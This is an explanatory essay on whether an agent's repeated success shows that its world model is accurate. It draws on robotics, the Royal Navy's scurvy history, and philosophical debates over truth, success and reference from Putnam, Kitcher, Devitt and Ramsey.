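# Does Successful Action Show That an Agent's Model of the World Is Accurate?

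## What it means for an agent to have an accurate model of its world

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on its observations and goals. People, many animals and some machines are agents. When an agent keeps achieving its goals, observers tend to infer that it knows how its world works. For example, they may infer that a pilot who lands safely year after year must understand how the aircraft handles, or that a rat that always finds the food must have some map of the maze. Such inferences may well be right, but people in several fields have argued about how far they hold. Philosophers of science ask whether a theory that predicts well has to be true. Machine learning researchers face a newer form of the question, because they can train an agent to succeed at a task without ever giving it a description of the world it acts in.

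An agent's *world model* is whatever in it allows the agent, or someone examining it, to predict the results of its actions. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers who mean different things by it can report progress that nobody can compare. The survey's core definition, which is narrow enough to work with, is that a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

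### A robot, a corridor and a lever

Imagine a robot in a corridor that ends in a shut door, with a lever on the wall beside it. Each pull of the lever has a 70% chance of opening the door. If a pull fails, nothing happens and the robot can try again with the same odds.

A *state* describes how things are at a given moment, which here means where the robot is and whether the door is open. The *transition function*, usually written P(s′ | s, a), gives the true probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. If the robot pulls the lever while the door is shut, the door opens with probability 0.7 and stays shut with probability 0.3. These probabilities are facts about the corridor and would be the same if the robot had a wrong model or no model.

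*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a simple *goal* as a set of states that the agent has to reach, either at the next step or eventually. Harder goals combine simple ones. Some are sequences of sub-goals, and the length of the sequence is the goal's depth, so "get through the door, then reach the parcel, then return to the start" has depth three. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds either by repairing a machine itself or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm, so a good choice depends on how likely each option is to work.

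A *policy* is the rule, learned or built in, that determines an agent's action from its situation and goal. "Pull the lever until the door opens, then roll through" is a good policy for this corridor, but it doesn't include the number 0.7. A policy can work very well without showing any obvious trace of the facts that make it work, which is the main reason to examine the inference from success to knowledge.

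Accuracy comes in degrees. Richens and colleagues count any approximation of the transition function as a world model if its errors stay within some bound, so a robot whose model puts the lever at 0.68, an error of 0.02, can still have a world model. A model can also leave things out without being wrong. Zhu points out that a model captures selected properties of a system for some purpose, so the robot's model can omit the colour of the walls and still be accurate about the lever.

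### Explicit models, implicit models and no model

Some agents have an *explicit* model, a separate component that makes predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes a well-known design of this kind, which divides the agent into a large neural network that learns to represent and predict the environment and a small controller that learns to perform the task with the large network's help. An engineer can check the accuracy of such a model fairly easily by giving it a state and an action and comparing its prediction with what happens. An explicit model also lets the agent plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model before it moves.

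Other agents are *model-free*. They learn a policy directly from trial and error, as training makes actions that led to reward more likely and other actions less likely. They have no component for making predictions. A model-free lever robot would come to pull the lever reliably, but no part of its design would hold the 0.7.

Such an agent might still have an *implicit* model, one that researchers can recover only from the agent's behaviour or its inner states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) mentions reports of model-free navigation agents that developed what look like internal maps, though nobody had designed a map into them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes explicit models, which simulate how the environment changes, from implicit ones, in which the knowledge is spread through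 learned representations. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) uses the terms differently, reserving "explicit" for hand-programmed simulators and calling learned networks implicit. Under that definition, Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor would be implicit.

The term "implicit model" could end up being applied to anything that works. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, even though its predictions are perfect. They instead look inside a system for something that corresponds in a simple way to the state of the world, and they don't require it to predict the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues do require such predictions, but they extract them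 from the policy alone and ignore the mechanism that produces it. If a model is defined as broadly as "whatever allows prediction", the lookup table does qualify, but it fails on a larger board because it has no entries for the new positions.

A successful agent may also have nothing that deserves to be called a model. The standard argument for this possibility comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Early mobile robots such as Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed their surroundings, constructed a model, planned a path inside the model and only then moved. According to *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), they were extremely slow even in surroundings that engineers had specially simplified for them, and much of the computing went into perception and building the model. Brooks proposed to skip building the model, on the principle that "the world is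 its own best model". *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) defends this principle on the grounds that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

The robot Herbert, from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, shows how far one can get on this principle. Its task was to wander about, find a soda can and carry it back to where the robot had started. It kept no internal record for longer than three seconds, and its control modules sent each other no messages. A laser-based can finder steered the robot until its arm faced a can, but did not signal to the arm that a can was there. Instead, the arm's controllers monitored the wheels and started the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would retract as if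 the robot had found it. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after passing through a door southbound, with one set of rules for an empty hand and another for a full one. It picked up cans more than 100 times, though Brooks describes only one finale in which it performed the whole errand. Herbert seemed to people watching to be planning paths and building a map, but it did neither.

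Critics took Brooks to be against all representation, which Brooks denied. The same paper describes another robot, Toto, that built a map from landmarks and used it to find short routes. Brooks rejected the complete, central model, arguing that nobody can obtain one and that competent action does not need one. Herbert does seem to show that an observer cannot infer that an agent has a map from a single well-performed errand. But Herbert found its way back because its designers had chosen the rules with care, so they did build in some knowledge of how turns at doors lead home, even if nothing in the robot used that knowledge to make predictions. Herbert shows less about agents with many errands. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition function. They add that this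 leaves open whether the agent uses that information, and in what sense it "knows" anything.

### Three ways of being right

If an agent has a model of its world, that model can be accurate in three respects. *Accuracy about outcomes* is being right about what the agent's actions bring about in familiar conditions. *Accuracy under change* is being right about results when the goal or the conditions are new. *Accuracy about hidden causes* is being right about the unobserved things and structure that produce what the agent observes.

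The British navy's long struggle with scurvy shows that a model can predict correctly and still be wrong about the cause. In 1799 the Royal Navy ordered its ships on foreign service to issue lemon juice, and cases fell sharply. The naval hospital at Haslar had admitted 1,457 scurvy cases in 1780; from 1806 to 1810, according to the blog Idle Words (2010), it admitted two. The belief that a daily ration of lemon juice would keep sailors free of scurvy was correct, and acting on it allowed a fleet to stay at sea for two years. But many people thought the juice worked because it was acidic. Scurvy is actually caused by a lack of vitamin C, which nobody isolated until 1932. The physician James Lind had already found that acids such as vinegar didn't work, as BlueSci's *forgotten knowledge* notes, but the theory survived.

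In 1860 the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, mainly to buy from British plantations. Limes are more acidic than lemons, so the change looked like an improvement according to the acidity theory of scurvy. But fresh lime juice has about a quarter of the power of lemon juice against scurvy, and the Navy's juice was no longer fresh by the time sailors drank it. It had stood in open tanks and run through copper tubing, and air and copper both help destroy vitamin C. The effects showed in 1875, when George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole. Within five weeks half the men in the sledging party were sick. Some of the men who had stayed on the ship and never missed their lime juice also fell ill.

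The Navy was accurate about outcomes for decades, but its model was wrong about the hidden cause and failed when the fruit changed. An agent can also be right under many changes and still not know the cause. Eighteenth-century physicians, according to Idle Words, knew that fresh food in general cures scurvy. That knowledge would have carried them safely through a shortage of lemons, even though they had never heard of vitamins. There is probably a limit to how much change an agent can handle without knowing the cause. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its conditions must have learned at least an approximate causal model of what generates its data. This conclusion depends heavily on how large the set of changes is.

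For the robot in the corridor, accuracy about outcomes means having a figure near 0.7 for the chance that a pull of the lever opens the door, with the corridor as it is. Accuracy under change covers more. If the robot is given a new goal, such as opening the door within two pulls, it can use the right figure for a single pull to calculate its chance of success without trying. That chance is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. But if a technician oils the mechanism, the robot can't work out the new chance of success from the figure 0.7. Richens and colleagues make the general point that coping with new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

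Here, a model is accurate about hidden causes if it correctly represents why three pulls in ten fail. Suppose the true cause is a worn latch inside the wall, where the robots have no sensors. One robot's model contains a worn latch that sticks on a random 30% of pulls. Another's contains an attendant behind the door who ignores a random 30% of pulls. Both models predict a 70% chance that the door opens on one pull and a 91% chance that it opens within two, so no number of pulls can show which is accurate. The technician can distinguish them by oiling the latch, because only the latch model predicts that the door will then open more often.

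### One success, a run of successes, and success across tasks

If the door opens on the robot's first pull, we can conclude very little about the accuracy of the robot's model. When the lever is the only way through, the robot should pull it whether its model gives a 0.99 or a 0.1 probability that the door will open, and the actual probability is 0.7 in either case.

A long run of successes on the same task is often only slightly more informative than a single success, though it looks far more impressive. Suppose each pull of a lever has a 0.7 chance of opening a door. A robot that keeps pulling until the door opens has a 0.3¹⁰ chance, about six in a million, of still being shut out after ten pulls, so it could get through every morning for years. That record counts against any model on which the lever is useless, but it fits any estimate above zero of the lever's chance of working. Successes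 can also continue after their original cause is gone. For some fifteen years after 1860, the Royal Navy issued lime juice that did little to prevent scurvy, yet saw few cases because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors were seldom far from fresh food.

*Systematic success* is success across many different actions that draw on the same beliefs, and it is a much harder test of a model. If the robot has one attempt to get through and can use either the lever or a side passage that is clear 60% of the time, the lever is the better choice. A robot that estimated the lever's chance of working at below 0.6 would wrongly choose the passage. If the passage were clear 80% of the time, it would be the better choice, and a robot with an estimate above 0.8 would wrongly choose the lever. A robot that plans with its estimate and chooses well in both cases must therefore have an estimate between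 0.6 and 0.8, and further choices of this kind can narrow the range. These choices don't show whether there is a latch or an attendant behind the door.

The inference from success to an accurate model has two steps, and it starts from an agent that succeeds, at best systematically. The first step is that, since the agent's actions work, its beliefs of the form "if I do this, I will get that" must be true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam calls these directive beliefs. The second is that, since these beliefs are true, the agent is also right about what lies behind the outcomes, such as the latch in the wall or the vitamin in the juice.

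## Putnam's argument that successful action requires true beliefs

Someone who flips a switch to get light usually does so because of a directive belief, in this case that flipping the switch will turn on the light. Putnam's five-step argument connects the truth of such beliefs with the success of the actions they guide.

1. An agent acts on directive beliefs. It wants something, believes that a certain action will get it, and so performs the action.
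2. If the agent acts on a false directive belief, the action fails.
3. So if too many of the agent's directive beliefs were false, most of its actions would fail.
4. Most of its actions succeed.
5. So enough of its directive beliefs are true.

The claim that acting on a false directive belief leads to failure is true almost by definition. If someone flips a switch and it produces no light, their belief that it would produce light was false. The claim can fail in rare cases, because somebody in another room might turn on the light at the same moment, and the person at the switch would get light without having produced it. Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, rules out such cases by counting an action as successful only if the action itself brings about what the agent wanted. On that definition, if an agent acts on 100 directive beliefs and 90 of the actions succeed, 90 of the beliefs were true.

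The link between success and true belief is looser where chance plays a part. If the robot in the corridor believed that its lever worked 99% of the time, it would be wrong, but about seven in ten of its pulls would still succeed. The argument also covers only beliefs that the agent acts on. A sailor may believe that seawater quenches thirst, and this does him no harm as long as the ship has fresh water. So the argument shows only that a successful agent is mostly right about what its actions bring about, in the situations where it has acted.

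Putnam had a larger use for success. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, treats realism as an empirical theory, and one of the facts the theory has to explain is that using language helps people reach their goals. His explanation is that speakers build a symbolic representation of their environment. He separates this from the question of what happens in a speaker's head when they understand a sentence. Take the sentence "there is a cow in the field". A psychologist could describe how a farmer handles it entirely in terms of how strongly the farmer's evidence supports it, and the description would be the same if the evidence were misleading and the field empty. But to explain why the farmer who acts on the sentence comes home with milk, one has to mention the cow. For Putnam, truth and reference belong in explanations of the farmer's success, and theories of understanding can do without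 them. (He also argued that success leaves open which things a speaker's words stand for.)

### From directive beliefs to background beliefs

Most beliefs do not have the form "if I do this, I will get that". For example, chemical engineers who invent new compounds rely on the periodic table, which describes elements but contains no instructions. The engineers' beliefs about the elements are *background beliefs*, which they use to work out what will happen if they heat or mix something. The argument needs a further step to show that a successful agent's background beliefs are also true.

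6. The agent infers its directive beliefs from background beliefs.
7. Directive beliefs inferred from true background beliefs are more likely to be true than directive beliefs inferred from false ones.
8. So, since enough of the agent's directive beliefs are true, its background beliefs are probably true as well.

The philosopher Paul Horwich relies on something close to the seventh step when he explains how true beliefs contribute to success. Beliefs about means and ends, he writes, are "more likely to be true if they are inferred from true premises". Wrenn, in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* (2011), reads this sentence in two ways. It might mean that a directive belief inferred from true premises is more likely to be true than false, which is plausible because people's ways of reasoning are mostly sound. Or it might mean that such a belief is more likely to be true than one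 inferred from false premises. Horwich gives no argument for this stronger claim, and Wrenn thinks it far from obvious. Sound reasoning can reach a true conclusion from false premises as well as from true ones, and the right false belief might be a better premise than a true one.

For example, the Royal Navy reasoned that acids cure scurvy and lemon juice is an acid, so giving sailors lemon juice would cure their scurvy. The reasoning is valid and the conclusion is true, but the first premise is false.

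A little probability theory shows why the inference from success needs the stronger claim. Let B be the hypothesis that the agent's background beliefs are true, and D the observation that a directive belief inferred from them is true. Bayes' rule gives the odds on B after the observation:

P(B | D) / P(not B | D) = [P(B) / P(not B)] × [P(D | B) / P(D | not B)]

Suppose B starts with a probability of 50%, and true background beliefs yield true directive beliefs 90% of the time. If false background beliefs do so only 30% of the time, the observation raises the probability of B to 75%. If the rate for false background beliefs is also 90%, the probability stays at 50%, and if it is 95%, the probability falls to about 49%. On its weaker reading, Horwich's sentence means only that P(D | B) is above one half. We learn nothing from success until we also know how well the agent would have done with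 false beliefs.

The stronger claim is surely right about false beliefs picked at random. Someone who navigates a town with a randomly drawn map will get lost. But agents tend to drop beliefs that lead them to fail, so the false beliefs they still hold are largely ones that have given the right answers so far. On tasks an agent has already practised, we would expect the same successes from a false belief of this sort as from a true one, so those successes are not evidence for either over the other. The two could lead to different results on new tasks.

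### Success by coincidence

Gamester describes three contestants on an imaginary game show who must choose between two closed boxes, one of which contains a cheque for a million pounds. In each case the host puts the cheque in box X, and the contestant, who believes it is there, chooses X. Alison wins the money. Bryan loses, because somebody has secretly moved the cheque to box Y. In Callum's case somebody has moved the cheque too, but a billionaire in the audience who loves box X is so pleased by his choice that she gives him a million pounds.

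Callum believed that choosing box X would make him rich, and it did. His directive belief was therefore true, as Putnam's five-step argument concludes. But it would be wrong to infer that his background beliefs were also true, because he believed the cheque was in box X and it wasn't.

On Gamester's account, Callum's success is a coincidence because it has two separate explanations and nothing connects them. Callum chose box X because he thought the cheque was in it, and his choice succeeded because the billionaire liked that box. Similarly, it is probably a coincidence that the Sun and the Moon look about equally large from the Earth. The apparent size of each is explained by its real size and distance, and nothing further connects the two. Alison's success is not a coincidence, because the facts that made her choice succeed are the facts she was relying on. If Callum had known about the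 billionaire and chosen box X for that reason, his success would not have been a coincidence either.

Wrenn (2021) gives a more everyday example of the problem in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*. Jack goes to a bucket to fetch water, believing that there is water in it. The bucket is empty, but a stranger is ready to give Jack all the water he wants if he tries the bucket. An observer who sees only that Jack went to the bucket and came back with water can't tell whether his belief was true.

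Watching Jack for longer helps only if he is unlikely to stay lucky. If the stranger turns up on one day in ten, at random, the chance that Jack gets water from an empty bucket five days in a row is one in 100,000, so after five successful days one can reasonably conclude that the bucket has water in it. But if the stranger waits there every morning, Jack can fetch water for years, correctly believing that going to the bucket gets him water but mistaken about why. To discover the mistake, he has to do something else that depends on the same belief. For example, the first time he tries to put out a fire with the bucket, he will find that it is empty.

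### Why systematic success needs more explanation

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks discussions of truth and success have focused too much on single actions. In his main example, which Wrenn recounts, Ophelia relies on a map to get around Elsinore. She finds her way to the brook, the chapel, the cliffs and the graveyard, and almost never gets lost. The natural explanation is that her map is accurate.

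One could instead explain each of her walks separately. She reached the brook because she believed that the path past the willows led there, and it did; she reached the chapel because of a true belief about another path, and so on. These explanations may all be correct, but a list of them leaves out the pattern in her successes. Wrenn compares such a list to explaining the ratio of males to females in a population by explaining why each individual is male or female. The list also gives no reason to expect Ophelia to find a place she has never visited, whereas we should expect her to find it if the map is accurate and the place is on it.

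Kitcher describes an action in two ways. The first is as what Ophelia would do, given her map and her wish to reach the chapel. The second is as what would get her there, if the map is accurate. Kitcher thinks we need to explain why the same action so regularly fits both descriptions, and his explanation is that the elements of her map correspond to elements of Elsinore.

In *Pragmatism and Realism*, Kitcher develops a similar case from the writings of William James. Observers first establish that a woman can lead them to Memorial Hall, so that they know what she means by the name. Then they take her to an unfamiliar part of the neighbourhood, hand her a map, and ask her to lead them back while thinking aloud. They hear her match symbols on the map to things around her, many of which she has never seen before. If the map is good and she reads it well, she gets there. Because she starts somewhere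 unfamiliar, it is hard to explain her success as a habit of walking a certain way home. Kitcher thinks that popularity, unlike success, is no reason to infer that something corresponds to the world, since tunes, recipes and false doctrines all spread widely.

Success at many tasks also supports the step to background beliefs, as Ophelia's map illustrates. If the map shows ten places, it yields 90 directive beliefs about how to get from one place to another, because a trip from each place can end at any of the other nine. If the map puts the chapel in the wrong place, the error affects the nine trips that start there and the nine that end there. A false belief about the chapel's location can easily give the right directions for one trip by luck, but for all 18 trips to go well, it would have to do so 18 times. Success on many varied trips is much less probable than success on one if the map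 is wrong, so by Bayes' rule it is much better evidence that the map is right.

Even this evidence supports the accuracy of only those features of the map that Ophelia's walks depend on. If every distance on the map is doubled, she can still follow the path past the willows to the brook, and she will notice the mistake only when it matters how long the walk takes. Her success also doesn't show that the map divides the landscape in the only correct way, and Kitcher himself insists that there are many. Geologists and keen walkers may draw the edge of Manhattan in different places to suit their own purposes, without either group being mistaken.

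Whitcomb (2004), in *Kitcher, Correspondence, and Success*, disagrees that Ophelia's pattern of success calls for a correspondence between map and terrain. Whitcomb suggests that the travellers who get from the castle to the brook are united by a shared belief that the map is accurate and shows a line joining the castle, the willows and the brook. But travellers with a bad map can share this belief and get lost. The belief explains why the successful travellers all set off in the same direction. Explaining why they arrive also requires the fact that the path leads to the brook, which Whitcomb's full explanation includes. Adding the corresponding fact for every trip amounts to listing the respects in which the map is accurate.

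Wrenn has a better objection, about what the correspondence consists in. On Kitcher's theory, Ophelia's mental symbols refer to places because they are causally connected to those places. Wrenn imagines that Ophelia has memorised her map, that lightning destroys the part of her brain that holds it, and that a perfect duplicate forms in its place by accident. The duplicate has no history of contact with Elsinore, yet Ophelia finds the chapel exactly as before. So the history of her model doesn't seem to help explain her success. What is in her head doesn't explain it alone either, because an identical Ophelia in a town with a different layout would make the same turns and end up somewhere else. Her success depends on how well her present model fits her present surroundings, and this is enough for anyone who wants to know whether the model is accurate.

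### Does truth explain success?

Much of this literature is about the nature of truth. Whitcomb distinguishes between arguments that use success to find out whether certain beliefs are true and arguments that use it to find out what truth is. The second kind targets *deflationists*, who hold that calling a belief true is only a way of asserting what it says. Their opponents argue that if true beliefs explain success, then truth must be a real property that helps explain it.

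Horwich, a deflationist, replies with the example of Bill, who wants a beer and believes that he can get one by nodding to the bartender. So he nods, and nodding does get him a beer. This seems to explain his success completely without using the word "true". Gamester objects that an explanation of the same form fits Callum, who wanted a million pounds and believed that choosing box X would get it. So he chose box X, and choosing it did get him the money. If this is all there is to say about anyone's success, nothing distinguishes Alison, who was right about the cheque, from Callum, who was lucky.

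In the 2021 paper, Wrenn accepts that deflationists have to account for this difference and tries to do so with a law about belief. To believe something is, in part, to be disposed to do things that would ordinarily succeed if it were so. Someone who believes that a neighbour is giving away puppies will ask the neighbour for one, and if the neighbour is giving them away, the request will ordinarily succeed. This holds whatever the belief is about, so acting on true beliefs ordinarily leads to success. Alison's win is an instance of this law, but no similar law links false beliefs with success, so Callum's win looks like a coincidence.

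This reply seems to work, and it leaves the two sides disagreeing less than they appear to. Both accept that people tend to succeed when things are as they believe them to be. They still disagree about whether the word "true" names a substantial property, but we can find out whether Ophelia's map is accurate without settling that.

However, the law that true beliefs ordinarily lead to success does not support inferring truth from success. For that, we need to know that false beliefs ordinarily lead to failure, which doesn't follow from the lack of a law that they succeed. For example, Jack's false belief about the bucket gets him water every day for as long as the stranger keeps coming.

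Natural selection doesn't show that successful action requires true beliefs either. Wrenn observes in the 2011 paper that creatures whose beliefs make them act badly tend to die before they reproduce, so we would expect the survivors' minds to produce effective actions. Gamester replies that this doesn't explain why the survivors' beliefs make their actions effective. Evolution selected a cheetah's legs for running fast, but we can still ask what makes them fast. Gamester answers that the beliefs work because they are true, which is plausible for beliefs about where the water is. But selection acts on results, so a creature that reliably reaches water by acting on false beliefs does as well as one that acts on true beliefs.

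### Agents without sentence-like beliefs

Putnam's argument starts from agents that act on beliefs that can be put into sentences. Wrenn doubts that even people always act this way, and cites research suggesting that perception and mental simulations often guide action directly. Someone who catches a ball probably hasn't inferred that moving a hand to a certain spot will catch it. If Wrenn is right, even the first step of the argument doesn't hold for everything people do, and the step that derives directive beliefs from background beliefs is even less well supported.

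We can restate the argument for an agent that has only a policy by replacing each directive belief with the fact that the agent performs a particular action when it is in a particular situation and has a particular goal. A false directive belief then becomes an action that does not achieve the goal. The conclusion becomes that the agent's policy picks an action that works in most of the situations the agent has met. This is true of a successful agent, but it only repeats that the agent is successful.

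Kitcher allows for such agents when he speaks of "behavior that is as if the agent has true beliefs about means-ends relations". An observer can write down a true sentence for everything a successful agent does, such as each turn the robot Herbert took to get home, but it doesn't follow that anything in the agent represents what those sentences state.

We can still ask a version of the question about background beliefs for an agent like this, namely whether it has something that many of its actions draw on, as Ophelia's walks all draw on her map. Her record of success doesn't settle this, because an agent that had learned each of the 90 trips separately, with no map, could have the same record. But suppose a landslide closes the path past the willows, and both agents come across it once, on the way to the brook. If Ophelia corrects her map, she will avoid the path on every later trip, including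 trips to places she hasn't visited since the landslide. The agent without a map has learned only that this way to the brook no longer works, so the next time it sets out for the chapel, it will take the same path and run into the landslide again.

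## What fixes what an internal state stands for

Ophelia's map is accurate partly because the mark for the chapel stands for the chapel. If that mark stood for the graveyard, the same map would be wrong. So an agent's model can be accurate or inaccurate only if something determines what its parts stand for. Putnam argued that success can't determine this, even for an agent whose every action succeeds. According to a rival theory, *success semantics*, success is what gives a belief its content.

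### Putnam's permutation argument

Suppose Jack has two buckets, an oak one full of water and an empty tin one, and calls them Oak and Tin. On the ordinary reading of his thoughts, "Oak" stands for the oak bucket, "Tin" for the tin bucket, and "is full" for whatever is full, which here is only the oak bucket. A second reading swaps the two buckets while the buckets themselves stay as they are, so "Oak" stands for the tin bucket, "Tin" for the oak bucket, and "is full" for only the tin bucket.

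| | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Oak" stands for | the oak bucket | the tin bucket |
| "Tin" stands for | the tin bucket | the oak bucket |
| "is full" stands for | the oak bucket only | the tin bucket only |
| "Oak is full" | true | true |
| "Tin is full" | false | false |
| "Something is full" | true | true |
| "Everything is full" | false | false |

Every sentence keeps its truth value, because the swap moves the names and the predicate together. The trick works for any number of objects. Let a reading I give each name a an object I(a) and each predicate F a set of objects I(F), so that "a is F" is true when I(a) belongs to I(F). Take any permutation π, a rearrangement that sends each object to an object and no two objects to the same one. Define a new reading by

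I\*(a) = π(I(a)) and I\*(F) = {π(x) : x belongs to I(F)}.

Then I\*(a) belongs to I\*(F) exactly when I(a) belongs to I(F). The truth values of sentences built with "not", "and", "some" and "every" depend only on such facts, so they stay the same too. Relations work the same way, with pairs of objects instead of single objects. If there are ten objects and each has a name, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, different readings on which the same sentences are true.

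Emptying the oak bucket and filling both the next day would not rule out the swapped reading if "is full" stands for the property of being next to a full bucket. "Oak is full" then means that the tin bucket is next to a full one, which is true exactly when the oak bucket is full. Putnam's own example has the same feature. He defined properties cat\* and mat\* so that, as things actually are, cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\*. Yet however the world had turned out, the claim that some cat is on some mat would be true exactly when its starred counterpart was.

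Directive beliefs don't help either. Jack believes that if he goes to Oak, he will get water. On the swapped reading, "goes to" relates Jack to a bucket when he walks to its neighbour, so the belief is still true, and he still comes home with water. His successes are the same on both readings, so they can't be evidence for one over the other.

If two readings make the same sentences true in every situation, Jack's model is equally accurate on both, and we are unsure only what it is about. Accuracy becomes a problem when someone picks a reading in order to make a model true. In the model of one of the robots in the corridor, an attendant behind the door ignores three pulls in ten, but those pulls actually failed because of a worn latch. If we take "attendant" to stand for the latch and "ignores" to stand for sticking, the robot was right about the hidden cause.

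Putnam thought this could be done for a whole science. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) explains why someone might agree. A detective can introduce a name that stands for whoever committed a series of murders. This works because the detective's other words already stand for things. But if we try to introduce all our words at once, as standing for whatever makes our total theory true, then almost any world contains enough things to make almost any theory true in countless ways. A theory that passed every test could not then be false. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had made much the same point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Lewis calls Putnam's conclusion incredible and takes the argument to show that something besides our theory must limit what our words stand for.

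### The causal reply

Causation is the most popular candidate for this limit. On a causal theory of reference, "cat" stands for cats because of the way cats have caused people to use the word. Jack's "Oak" stands for the oak bucket because he was looking at that bucket when he named it.

Putnam replied that the causal account is just more theory. The causal theorist has added sentences containing the word "causes", and we can reinterpret that word along with all the others, so the enlarged theory will still be true on many odd readings.

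In *On Determining Reference* (1997), Devitt repeats his 1983 argument that this reply begs the question, and Lewis agrees. The causal theorist requires that names stand for what in fact caused them, not that a reading make the sentence "names stand for what caused them" true. The swapped reading of "Oak" fails that requirement. Similarly, a key opens a lock because of its shape, and reinterpreting the word "shape" doesn't change that. Lewis admits that a determined sceptic can keep asking what fixes the meaning of each new answer, and can't lose under the usual rules of debate, but he thinks that winning a debate doesn't show that the sceptic is right.

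This seems right, but by 1997 Devitt no longer found it sufficient. The word "cat" also has causal connections of some sort to dogs, so someone could describe a different causal relation, causation\*, that links "cat" to dogs, and build a rival theory of reference\* on it. The causal theorist then has to explain what makes reference, rather than reference\*, special.

Devitt answers that reference helps explain what people do. A woman sees Devitt's cat Nana, has a thought that means "I love that cat", and strokes Nana. If the thought had been about hating the neighbour's dog Fido, she might have chased Fido. An odd reading on which her actual thought is about dogs does not help explain why she stroked the cat. Devitt also uses Putnam's directive beliefs against him. If the woman acts on a true belief that doing x will get her y, she gets what "y" stands for, but on the odd reading "y" stands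 for something she may never get.

A simple experiment can separate the readings without relying on anyone's words, which matters because Putnam could reply that "gets" is open to reinterpretation too. If someone moves the oak bucket across the yard while Jack watches, he will walk across the yard to it, but moving the tin bucket won't change his route. His "Oak" thoughts therefore respond to the oak bucket and steer him to it.

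Some finer distinctions are hard to draw with such experiments. Whatever affects Jack by way of the bucket also affects him by way of the side that faces him. Devitt concedes that causal theories have trouble explaining why "Nana" stands for a cat and not for part of a cat, or why "cat" stands for cats and not for mammals. He also has no answer he finds satisfactory to Putnam's objection that people's interests, not nature, determine which of an event's many conditions count as its cause.

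Lewis prefers another limit, which he credits to G. H. Merrill. Some classes of things, such as silver things, are natural, and others are arbitrary. Words stand for the more natural candidates unless there is good reason to think otherwise. This rules out cherries that count as cats\*. Van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, notes that this limit requires a real division between natural and arbitrary classes. The limit can also fail in a small enough world. If exactly one of Jack's buckets is always full, then on the swapped reading "is full" can stand for being empty, which is about as natural a property as being full. In that case, we need causation to establish that Jack is thinking about the full bucket.

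### Success as the source of content

Devitt uses thoughts to explain actions, whether or not the actions succeed. He thinks it is a mistake to determine reference by looking at the explanation of success, which is close to what success semantics does.

The idea comes from Frank Ramsey's 1927 paper "Facts and Propositions", which is the starting point for *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012). Ramsey imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if they are poisonous and not otherwise, so Ramsey suggested that we can call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. In general, a set of actions counts as a belief that p when p is necessary and sufficient for those actions to be useful. Ramsey applied the idea only to simple cases, not to beliefs that people consciously put into words.

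J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's principle to all beliefs in 1990. On his formula, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it would cause, in combination with any desire, fulfil that desire. The words "any desire" matter most, because the same belief causes different actions when combined with different desires. If Jack has a certain belief about the oak bucket, he will drink from it when he is thirsty, empty it over a fire, and avoid kicking it when he wants a dry floor. The same fact makes all these actions work: there is water in the bucket. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that the formula also covers actions the agent never takes. A useful belief can therefore still be false. In 1810 the Navy's belief that acids cure scurvy had only helped sailors, but it was already false on Whyte's formula because it would also have led the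 Navy to choose limes over lemons.

However, the formula applies to whole beliefs, and Putnam's swap doesn't change their truth conditions. "The oak bucket is full" and "the tin bucket is next to a full one" guarantee the success of the same actions. Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics therefore explains what the parts of a belief stand for. On his account, quoted in *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018), a part stands for an object if actions based on beliefs containing that part typically succeed, when they do, partly because of something about the object. For example, Jack gets his drink because of what is in the oak bucket. This answers Putnam only if "because" picks out real causes, so Blackburn relies on much the same assumption as Devitt.

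### Obstacles the agent never thought of

Contrary to Whyte's formula, true beliefs often don't guarantee success. One reason is that an action usually depends on several beliefs, and a false one can make it fail. Nanay describes the standard answer, which treats truth conditions like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. If belief B₁ combines with B₂ and B₃ to produce one action, and with B₄ and B₅ to produce another, then B₁'s truth condition is what it contributes to the success of both.

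Robert Brandom raised the harder problem that an agent whose beliefs are all true can still fail because of something it has no belief about. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard, but the cupboard is locked. Dokic and Engel add the example of a glass glued to the table, along with John Perry's worry about gravity. Someone who reached for a drink on the Moon might spill it on their face, but it's hard to believe that everyone who picks up a glass on Earth has a view about gravity.

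Whyte replies that the agent also has a general belief that nothing will get in its way. If the cupboard turns out to be locked, that belief was false. Nanay objects that people can act without such a belief. Not believing that there is an obstacle is different from believing that there is none, and people often try things that they know may not work. If we instead define the extra belief as whatever would have to be true for success to follow, then "true beliefs guarantee success" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any particular belief. González de Prado Salas thinks this last objection is too quick, since we could still compare many actions that share a belief and see what they have in common.

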